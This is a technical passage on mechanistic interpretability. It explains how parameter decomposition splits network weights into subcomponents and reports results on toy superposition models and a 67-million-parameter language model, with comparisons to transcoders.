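2. A small network gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 for each input. The method multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and the output must stay almost the same.
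3. The importances must be as small as possible.

Training therefore requires that a subcomponent with an importance of 0 be removable by any amount and in any combination with other unimportant ones. This is a stricter causal test than removing one latent at a time.

In the toy superposition model, the expected answer is one subcomponent for each column of W, because the network needs a column only when the corresponding feature is active. The model had five features in two dimensions, and the method had 20 subcomponents available. Five of them each came to match one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost zero. The researchers measured the highest cosine similarity between each column and any subcomponent, and the ratio of their lengths.

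| Toy model | Mean best cosine | Mean length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, extra layer | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, extra layer | 1.000 | 1.031 |

With 20 candidates in two dimensions, a high cosine is easy to get. The lengths are better evidence, as is the fact that the unneeded subcomponents nearly vanished. An earlier version of the method produced length ratios of about 0.9, a shrinkage similar to that of an SAE with an L1 penalty.

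The extra layer multiplies h by the identity matrix, so it leaves h unchanged. A transcoder trained on such a layer can keep splitting it into more specific latents as its dictionary grows. In the smaller model, parameter decomposition found two subcomponents for the layer, as many as there are dimensions, because more subcomponents would not have reduced the loss. This is an advantage over methods whose results depend on how many latents the researcher provides.

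But agreement with an expected list doesn't prove the list is right. The researchers also applied the method to the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and found 100 subcomponents in its input weights, one for each function they expected it to compute. According to Bhagat and colleagues, however, this network works more like a linear filter for 50 mixtures of the inputs. The 100 subcomponents may correctly describe how each input reaches the neurons, but they don't show what the neurons do with it. The result also depended on the importance penalty. When the penalty was too strong, the output weights split into about 100 pieces instead of the 50 that always act together.

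The method still depends on the data, too. Take the toy model trained on pairs with equal values, where W has the columns (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Splitting W into its four columns makes two subcomponents important for every input. W is also the sum of two subcomponents that write along the diagonals:

u₁ = (1, 1), v₁ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)

u₂ = (1, −1), v₂ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

For any pair with equal values, one of these gives zero and the other gives the whole of h, so only one is important. The importance penalty therefore favours the diagonals, as the L1 penalty did, though nobody seems to have run this experiment. If the two values vary independently, both decompositions need two subcomponents per input, and the penalty favours neither.

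*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds a penalty that would help in that case, because the penalty is larger for a subcomponent that is important on many inputs. Each column is important for half the inputs, while each diagonal subcomponent is important for nearly all of them. The researchers introduced the penalty for a related reason, to stop one subcomponent from combining unrelated mechanisms that are never active together. They also replaced some of the random removals with removals chosen to do as much damage as possible.

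They applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. When they kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level it had reached after about 12% of its original training. The subcomponents gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders did under the usual training objectives, but this advantage was no longer clear when the researchers matched the objectives.

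The damage test measures more directly how well the decomposition isolates what the network uses. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful removals among supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models was 0.83. After 160 steps, it was 25. This means that many subcomponents that look unimportant can still change the output when removed in certain combinations. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such attacks is not necessarily desirable. They also note that calling the parts of a language model its true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.
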